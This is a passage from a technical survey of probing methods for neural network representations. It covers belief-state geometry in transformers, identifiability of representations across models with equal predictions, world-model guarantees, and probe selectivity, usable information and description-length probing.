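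$$\Pr(S_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big[\Pr(S_t \mid z_i) - \Pr(S_t)\big]$$

Here $S_t$ is the hidden state at the current position and $z_i$ is the token at position $i$. The formula ignores how tokens modify each other's evidence, so it gives only an approximate belief.

In the Mess3 family, a token's evidence about the current state is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for every step back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. When $x$ was 0.15, the attention weights of a trained one-layer transformer fell as predicted, with each step back multiplying them by about 0.55. When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the evidence should alternate in sign from one step to the next. A single attention head can't reproduce this because its weights are never negative. One-head models did worse on these sources, and two-head models reached the predicted solution.

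After attention, the activations formed a fractal like the one from the formula, which differs from the fractal of true beliefs. The multilayer perceptron then changed it into the correct shape. We learn more from these results than we could from a probe score, because the theory predicted the attention weights and the intermediate shape as well as the final one. The results cover only small transformers and one family of sources, and the predicted intermediate shapes fit less well when the tokens were very clear.

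### Different generators of the same text

All these experiments take their labels from a hidden Markov model that the researchers chose. The text doesn't determine that choice, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities.

No amount of text could distinguish the following three generators, because each produces a series of fair coin tosses. The first has a single state and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second has two states, P and Q. From either state, it is equally likely to emit a 0 and move to P or emit a 1 and move to Q. The third also has two states, but it tosses a fair coin in both and switches between them at random, regardless of the result.

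The belief states still differ. The first generator has only one state, so the reader has no uncertainty about it. In the second, the last token reveals the state, so the reader always knows it. In the third, a belief that starts at (1/2, 1/2) stays there. A researcher who assumed the second generator could train a probe to identify the hidden state with perfect accuracy from any representation that records the current token. But the state doesn't help predict the next toss, so a model that discarded it would predict just as well.

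Shai and colleagues answer that every process has one canonical description, which represents a context by the probabilities it gives to all possible future sequences. They associate this description with a minimal generator and expect transformers to represent beliefs over that generator's states. The minimal generator for the coin has one state, which removes the spurious variable. The names of the states are still arbitrary. The choice of coordinates is too, because we can often replace the states with linear combinations of them without changing any prediction. Similar linear changes connect whole models that make the same predictions.

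The number of states can also depend on whether we describe the source as one process or several. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel and encoded each combination of outputs as a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Describing the five processes jointly takes $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, and beliefs about them vary in 242 of those. Tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in all, and loses no information because the processes are independent.

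Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each process from the trained transformer's activations. Those beliefs are linear functions of a belief about all the processes together, so the regression could have succeeded whether the model tracked the processes separately or jointly. The researchers therefore counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. The answer was 11, close to the 10 expected from separate tracking and far from the 135 expected from joint tracking.

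Shai and colleagues (2026) then replaced some tokens with random ones, which creates dependencies between the beliefs about different processes and makes separate tracking less accurate. The models' activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if the noise was heavy. This is good evidence that the models' inductive bias favours tracking the processes separately, at least for small models and artificial data. But the study used processes whose next outputs reveal the beliefs, as Mess3 does, so it doesn't test whether the models kept information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

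### Belief states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the process that generates natural language, and a full set of beliefs about it would have far more dimensions than a model's activations. Researchers have approached the problem in stages.

Li and colleagues gave pretrained Qwen models, with up to 4 billion parameters, a stream of tokens from a hidden Markov model that the Qwen models had never encountered. Linear probes could recover both the belief state and the part of it that does not affect the next-token distribution. However, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a pretrained model's estimates of a mean and a standard deviation lie on smooth, curved surfaces in its activations rather than flat ones.

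*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known hidden variable to prose. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea shifted its activations at every token in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed over time, moving only to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the text. A linear probe on this transformer recovered the correct beliefs about which direction was active with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

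A second transformer learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn. It scored 0.41 on the same test documents as the first. Most of the first model's score thus required only recognising the current direction from its effect on the text. The remaining 0.08 may come from knowledge of the ring. The two models scored alike on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where such knowledge can't help, which supports this explanation.

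Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states that had not been planted there. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Levinson grouped these directions and found thirteen groups whose activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the shape that beliefs over a few states would have.

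Such a shape can also arise without any mixture of states, if each direction covers a different kind of context. Levinson therefore tested whether a context's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single direction in the group. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Having only three random groups weakens this comparison. If chance alone determined which five of the sixteen groups passed, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time.

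One of the five seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. It also had the highest score, 0.42, when Levinson altered the activations to shift the model's text from one corner's type to another's. The random groups scored 0.15 to 0.36. But an evaluating model could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and confirming them would require natural text with reliable labels for the hidden state.

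## What two models with the same predictions must share

Suppose two language models assign the same probability to every next token in every context, and a probe recovers some variable from one of them. If a probe of the same kind must also succeed on the other, the result is a fact about the distribution that both models learned. If not, the result may be due to one network's architecture, initial weights or training run. Identifiability theory studies how much the representations of two such models can differ.

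### Why observations alone do not reveal their causes

The theory grew out of an older statistical problem, the recovery of hidden factors from data that mix them. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent factors, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose we observe only a rotated version of them, $x = Us$, where $U$ is a rotation matrix. The density of the data is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$$

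The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so it does not depend on $U$. A plot of the data is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The factors $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are each an even mixture of the original two, but they are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. They explain the data equally well, so no amount of data would show which pair generated it.

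Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in their review, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, that the factors of a linear mixture can be identified if they are assumed to be independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square when plotted against each other, so a rotation is visible. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such departures from the Gaussian to separate mixed signals.

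This remedy fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, for any two random variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), point out that, absurdly, any observed variable could then count as one of the independent factors. One can also build a rival to a given set of factors by stretching the scale of each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating the result by 45 degrees, and reversing the stretching. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both of them.

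Locatello and colleagues proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A disentangled representation has a separate component for each factor. For two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many other models produce the same data from factors that mix the originals. A representation that is disentangled for one of these models is entangled for another, and a learning method cannot determine from the data alone which model is correct. The theorem covers arbitrary data sets, but Locatello and colleagues note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that real data may have structure that favours one solution, so a method with suitable inductive biases could still find the right factors.

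Extra observations can also help. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each data point comes with an auxiliary variable, such as its time index, the preceding observations, or the sound that accompanies an image. The factors are independent given this variable, but their distributions change with it. Suppose the first Gaussian factor has variance 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while the second always has variance 1. In the afternoon, the two rotated factors have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so we can reject them because they are no longer independent. Khemakhem and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear mixtures, provided that the distributions vary enough. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), their guarantee requires, among other things, an infinitely flexible model, infinite data and training that reaches the global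 optimum.

### Equal predictions and the final layer

All of this concerns recovering the true factors. Comparing two language models is an easier problem, because the models can agree even if neither has recovered them.

Most language models compute their predictions as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the context $x$, just before the output layer, and $g(y)$ is the output layer's vector for the token $y$. Both are lists of $M$ numbers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) derive the main result for such models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and compare its probability with that of another token. The denominators cancel, leaving

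$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = \left(g(y) - g(y_0)\right)^\top f(x)$$

A second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, makes the same predictions, so its log-ratios are the same. Take $M$ tokens other than $y_0$ and put their difference vectors, $g(y) - g(y_0)$, into the columns of a matrix $L$. Do the same for the second model to get $L'$. Then, for every context,

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$$

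If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible and is the same for every context. The two models may have entirely different weights, but their final representations differ only by this linear map.

A linear probe on the first model computes $Wf(x) + b$, which equals $(WA)f'(x) + b$. The probe with weights $WA$ therefore gives the same answers on the second model, and has the same accuracy. The same is true of multilayer perceptron probes, which also begin by multiplying the representation by a matrix. The argument works in both directions, so if no linear probe can read a variable from one model, none can read it from the other. Researchers might still measure different scores, because $A$ can shrink some directions and stretch others, and training that penalises large weights may then fail to find the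 matching probe. $A$ also does not generally preserve distances or angles between representations.

The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is the diversity condition. It requires at least $M + 1$ tokens whose output vectors have $M$ linearly independent differences. The smallest GPT-2 model has representations of 768 numbers, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and its vocabulary has about 50,000. Roeder and colleagues add that random initial weights and ordinary training almost never make the differences exactly dependent. The differences could still be nearly dependent, in which case a tiny difference between the models' log-ratios could correspond to a large difference between their representations.

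The result fails without diversity. For example, if a model has two-number representations and only two tokens, "yes" and "no", whose output vectors differ by $(1, 0)$, only the first number affects its predictions. Two such models could make the same predictions even if one uses the second number to record whether the text is in English and the other always sets it to zero. If the first number gives no clue to the language, a probe for English would be perfect on the first model and no better than guessing on the second. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 are close to this case, because they had 64-number representations but only three tokens. Equal predictions would therefore determine at most two of the 64 dimensions.

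Diversity also limits what the final layer can represent. If $r(x)$ is the list of $M$ log-ratios, then $f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} r(x)$, so a linear probe on the final layer can recover only what a linear probe could recover from these log-ratios. Two contexts with the same next-token distribution have the same final representation. In the ring of four, the counter's position after an odd number of steps doesn't help predict the next token. Under diversity, a model that predicts perfectly therefore can't encode that position in its final layer, whether it adds 1 or subtracts 1, though it could encode it in an earlier layer. The theorem therefore doesn't support probing results about hidden variables that the next-token probabilities don't reveal.

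Roeder and colleagues tested how far the result extends in practice by comparing four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. The final layers were more strongly correlated across models than any of three earlier layers. The four models differ in their predictions and number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the pattern is what you would expect if it held approximately. In smaller experiments on images, separately trained networks became more similar as the amount of data and the size of the network increased.

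### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop both the diversity condition and the assumption that the two models' representations have the same number of dimensions. They first remove the part of each final representation that has no effect on the relative probability of any token. If the representations span the whole space, the remaining part of each is its projection onto the span of the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$. Two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects these remaining parts, with a matching map for the output vectors. The remaining parts must therefore have the same number of dimensions, even if one model's full representations have 768 dimensions and the other's have 1,600. The removed parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

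They then ask which linear properties the equivalent models share. Most of these properties involve a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model has *relational linearity* for $q$ if a fixed matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ turn the representation of the text into that of the text with the question added:

$$P\, f(s \text{ followed by } q) = P\left(A_q f(s) + a_q\right)$$

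The projection $P$ keeps only the dimensions that matter for the chosen answers. The all-or-none theorem is that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same next-token distribution. It requires that the dimensions on both sides of the equation lie in the parts that affect predictions, which is always true under diversity.

Equivalent models also share two properties that follow from relational linearity. One is linear probing, which Marconato and colleagues define as the existence of $W$ and $b$ such that $\mathrm{softmax}(Wf(s) + b)$ equals the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" after the question. These probabilities depend only on the distribution, so they are the same for all equivalent models, and the linear map between the models gives the new $W$. This definition is stricter than usual because the probe must match the model's own answers exactly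 for every text. But an ordinary probe also carries over if it uses only the part of the representation that affects predictions, since a researcher's labels don't depend on the model either. The other is that a direction between output vectors, such as the one from "Roma" to "Rome", encodes the answer to a question, in this case whether the text is in Italian or English.

The vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions. Only the components that affect predictions must stay parallel. For these components, being parallel means that the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context, which depends only on the distribution the models share.

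Researchers nevertheless often see parallel steps when they plot representations along the directions of greatest variation. Large distortions in the part of the representations that does not affect predictions would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in real models, either because the diversity condition happens to hold or because the architecture and training favour less distorted solutions. If the second explanation is right, a regularity can appear in every model examined without following from the models' predictions.

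### Relating representations to concepts

None of these theorems says what the shared representation contains. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete latent concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context and the next token. They conclude that the final representation is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\left[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\right]_i + b$$

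The bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concept values, given the context. It resembles a belief state, but with log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

The result needs several assumptions besides diversity and a model that has learned the true next-token distribution:

- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Seeing one of the tokens used for the diversity condition, without its context, supports almost the same beliefs about the concepts as seeing the reference token.
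- Given the context, exchanging one of these tokens for the reference token also makes little difference to those beliefs.

Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild because each token reflects only a few concepts and each concept can produce many tokens. But the second condition is hard to meet with an ordinary vocabulary unless enough of its tokens carry little information about any concept. "Senator" and "goalkeeper", for example, support very different beliefs about the topic, and a model whose representations each contain 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 suitable tokens.

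The formula makes the representation a linear function of the log-probabilities, but a linear probe can't in general recover all of them from the representation. Twenty yes-or-no concepts, for example, have about a million combinations of values, and $A$ compresses the log-probabilities of those combinations into a few thousand numbers. To derive a direction for a single concept, Liu and colleagues further assume that the context alone almost determines the concepts. The theorem also takes the concepts as given and doesn't require them to be ones that people would recognise.

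### Models with nearly the same predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects the two models' representations.

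Two models can make nearly the same predictions even though a linear probe works on one and fails on the other. Suppose two image classifiers represent each image with two numbers, placing cats, dogs, cars and trucks at the four corners of a square. The order around the square is cat, dog, car, truck in the first classifier and cat, car, dog, truck in the second. The output vector for each label points at that label's corner. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre and the output vectors have length 10, both classifiers give the correct label a probability above 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. In the first, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, so a linear probe for "animal" scores 100%. In the second, the animals are at opposite corners, so no linear probe can score above 75% if the four labels are equally common.

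The two classifiers disagree only about labels to which both assign very low probability. For a picture of a cat, the first makes "dog" about 22,000 times as probable as "car", and the second does the reverse. The linear map depends on all such log-ratios, but the KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable labels. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the representations, after the best linear alignment, never rose above 0.001. Language models also give most tokens a negligible probability in most contexts, so two of them could likewise make nearly the same predictions with representations that are far from linearly related.

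Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, again with two-number representations, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses, and the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not close. The result is evidence that equally good models can have different representations, but it is not an instance of the theorem.

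They also define a stricter distance, based on how much the differences between the two models' rescaled log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the dimension of the representations and 0 means a perfect match. For $M = 768$, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, and even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. On an artificial task, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, which suggests that the inductive biases of larger networks may explain some of the similarity that the theory doesn't guarantee.

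Most probing studies read from earlier layers, which these theorems don't cover. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate representations as an open problem. Two networks can reach the same output by different intermediate steps. A probing result from a middle layer therefore needs support from repeated training runs, even when the models make the same predictions.

### Contexts outside the training distribution

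Two models with perfect test loss are guaranteed to make the same predictions only on contexts that occur in the data distribution. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa", where an a follows a b, has probability zero in the training distribution, so the loss does not constrain how a model continues it.

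The transformer completed such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, adding an objective that encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but they produced equal numbers of a's and b's at very different rates. The 43.7% rate must therefore come from the inductive biases of the model and its training.

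Contexts that are merely rare cause a similar problem. Reizinger and colleagues considered a distribution in which a perfect model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They proved that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer after a long prompt of this kind, because such prompts are so improbable that errors on them add little to the divergence.

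The equation $f(x) = Af'(x)$ follows only for contexts on which the two models make the same predictions. A probe's counterpart on the second model will match the original probe in those contexts, but the counterpart may fail on unusual prompts even if the original works on them.

### Learned models of an environment

Researchers have recently proved stronger results for world models, and these do concern the true latent variables. In this literature, a world model is a network that infers the state of an environment from observations such as video frames and predicts how that state will change. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a training method that uses pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames. The method makes the representations of each pair as similar as possible while keeping the overall distribution of representations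 Gaussian, which prevents the network from giving every observation the same representation.

They assume that the latent variables $z$ are independent and Gaussian, and that they change between the two observations according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The network sees $z$ only through an unknown nonlinear function. Any representation is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and the part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ across the pair. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and about 0.73 for the cubic. Nonlinear distortion thus always makes the pairs less similar, and the best possible representation is a rotation or reflection of the true variables. The pairs provide the extra information that single observations lack. They rule out the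 nonlinear rivals, and the rotation that remains is harmless to a linear probe.

Unlike the guarantee for next-token predictors, this one still holds when training is imperfect. If the loss is close to its minimum, the representation is close to a rotation of the true variables, because the loss compares the representations themselves. But Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, the guarantee holds only when that distribution is Gaussian.

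*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds actions, so the state follows $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, where $a_t$ is the action and $\xi_t$ is noise. The paper proves that training recovers the state and the dynamics, up to a rotation, under two conditions. One is that the least predictable state variable is still more predictable than any nonlinear function of the others. This condition fails if the predictable share of the variance is 0.9 for one variable and 0.5 for another, because the square of the first can have a predictable share of 0.81, and training may recover that square instead of the second variable.

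The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If a driver always brakes at the same distance from an obstacle, the data can't separate the effect of braking from the effect of being at that distance. The model may then predict ordinary driving well but be wrong about what would happen if the driver didn't brake. Zhang and colleagues show that such counterfactual errors can grow in inverse proportion to how much actions vary in the direction where they vary least.

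Experiments suggest that current world models often fall short of this ideal. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three of these models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They trained nonlinear probes to read the physical state and expressed each error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22%, and were clearly higher when the models learned from images than when they received the state directly. A single image doesn't show velocity, so a model has to infer it from several frames.

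Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found failures that missing information can't explain. They gave LeWM, which applies the LeJEPA method to control, the complete state of the cart and pole after passing it through invertible nonlinear layers, so the input still determined the state exactly. LeWM solved the task with one such layer but failed with two or more. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the simulated systems are deterministic and partly nonlinear, whereas the theorems assume Gaussian noise and linear dynamics. But they do show that a guarantee about the best possible representation may not apply to the one that training finds.

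A probe may also fail to detect a faulty world model. In one test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the representation and added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but the controller that relied on those predictions did steadily worse as the noise increased.

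## When the probe learns the task itself

In the test with the noisy controller, the researchers put the true state into the representation, so the probes only had to read it. With an ordinary network, nobody knows beforehand what a representation holds. A probe that predicts a variable correctly may have read its value from the representation or computed it from other information there.

In the robot programs example, a probe could learn from its labels to execute the actions itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this concern is general, because a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input.

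### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose a network stores two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The Random-Random-XOR process generates its third bit by this rule. A researcher trains probes to predict the exclusive-or from the stored pair.

A linear probe ends up at chance. The exclusive-or is 1 in half the cases where $a$ is 1 and in half the cases where $a$ is 0, and the same goes for $b$, so neither bit is any guide by itself. A linear probe can only add a contribution from one bit to a contribution from the other. Ordinary training therefore leaves both weights at zero and gives every case a probability of 1/2. (Someone who chose the weights by hand could get three of the four combinations right, but never all four.)

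A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to get every case right. It can compute

$$\hat{y} = \max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

which is 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1. The probe did this calculation, and the network only stored the bits.

A second network computes the exclusive-or and stores it as a third number. Both probes are perfectly accurate on this network, but only the linear probe's accuracy distinguishes it from the first network, which doesn't compute the exclusive-or.

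### Random tags as a test of memory

Hewitt and Liang tried to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag every time the word appeared. "Walk" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

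They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, with about 40,000 training sentences and 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than twenty points on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

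Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier to read there, rather than from a better representation of grammar.

Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags, and a review by Barez and colleagues presents it as the baseline for probe performance. However, the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags is doubtful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such tags fell substantially when the probes used a random model instead of a trained one, so the control score also depends on the representation. Belinkov adds that the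 method suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences.

More fundamentally, memorising a list is different from computing a rule. The two-unit probe for the exclusive-or has almost no capacity to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags, but it computes the exclusive-or perfectly. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that a probe hasn't memorised its labels, but weak evidence that it isn't computing the property itself. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but it can't establish that.

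Hewitt and Liang found that one of their own probes may have computed some tags itself. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the nonlinear probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combined them.

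### Why information content cannot be the question

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite conclusion from the same worry in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that if probing measures how much information a representation holds about a tag, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding it, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

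Let $H(T)$ be the uncertainty about the tag $T$ before anyone sees the representation $R$, in bits. A probe $q$ leaves some uncertainty, measured by its average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ on new examples. The information that $R$ holds about $T$ satisfies

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The gap between the two sides is the probe's error, so a better probe always gives a better estimate, and a deliberately weak probe only underestimates the information.

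Their second step shows that the quantity is useless for studying networks. By the data processing inequality, a representation can't contain more information about the tag than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that it doesn't contain less either if every word in every context receives a different vector, because one could then in principle recover the whole sentence from the vector. This assumption is mild, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly, though it ignores the limited precision of computers. It holds equally well for most untrained networks, so their vectors contain as much information about the tag as those of trained networks.

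They also measured how much information context adds to the word alone. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the best probe on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, reduced it to 0.39. So context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT's probe left less uncertainty than fastText's in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits, while fastText's left 0.23. Under their assumptions, context cannot reduce the information available, so even the best of 50 trained probes evidently failed to extract everything BERT's vectors contained.

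Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, with perfect probes, this difference would describe English or Turkish and reveal nothing about BERT. They conclude that research should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction. Their argument doesn't remove the original worry, because both networks in the exclusive-or example hold exactly one bit of information about the answer even though only one of them computed it.

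### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one definition of ease. They first choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

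The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees nothing. For linear probes, the network that stores only $a$ and $b$ has 0 bits of usable information about their exclusive-or, and the network that also stores the answer has 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which the data processing inequality forbids for ordinary information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains nonlinear probes with two hidden units, both networks have 1 bit. If it contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies again.

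This definition makes researchers state which set of predictors they allow, a choice they otherwise leave unstated, but it doesn't tell them which set to choose. Xu and colleagues point out that too rich a set may overfit the sample, while too simple a set may miss the relationship. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. To learn what the rest of the network could use, a researcher would need predictors that resemble the later layers. In a transformer these layers include nonlinear components, so linear probes are not the obvious choice, but any richer set would bring back the exclusive-or problem.

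### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations of many words, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is about 0.01 bits when $p$ is 0.99 and 5.5 bits when the probe guesses uniformly among 45 tags.

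The receiver has no trained probe at the start, so the two build one as they go. In this "online code", the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random weights. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with blocks that roughly double in size. The total is

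$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} c_j$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $c_j$ is the number of bits that block $j$ costs under the probe trained on all the blocks before it. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples makes all the later blocks cheap. One that needs most of the data to reach the same final accuracy pays for its poor predictions along the way.

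Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags on ELMo. Sending all 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. With a probe on ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, although the final accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. On the embedding layer below it, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits (302 kilobits against 173). Eight of the ten probes of different sizes and depths tested on this layer were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags never had a shorter description length.

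They also tried a code that transmits the probe's weights directly and removes unnecessary units during training. For the real tags on the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. So the method finds a suitable probe size for each task, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

Belinkov objects that the result still depends on the probe and on the data used to train it and the network. Description length is also better at detecting arbitrary labels than at locating a computation. The exclusive-or is a simple rule, so a nonlinear probe could learn it from relatively few examples and encode the remaining labels compactly, even if the network had stored only the two input bits. A short code shows that the labels have a simple relationship to the representation, but this may be because the probe has little left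 to compute or because the whole task is easy.

### The head start a representation gives a probe

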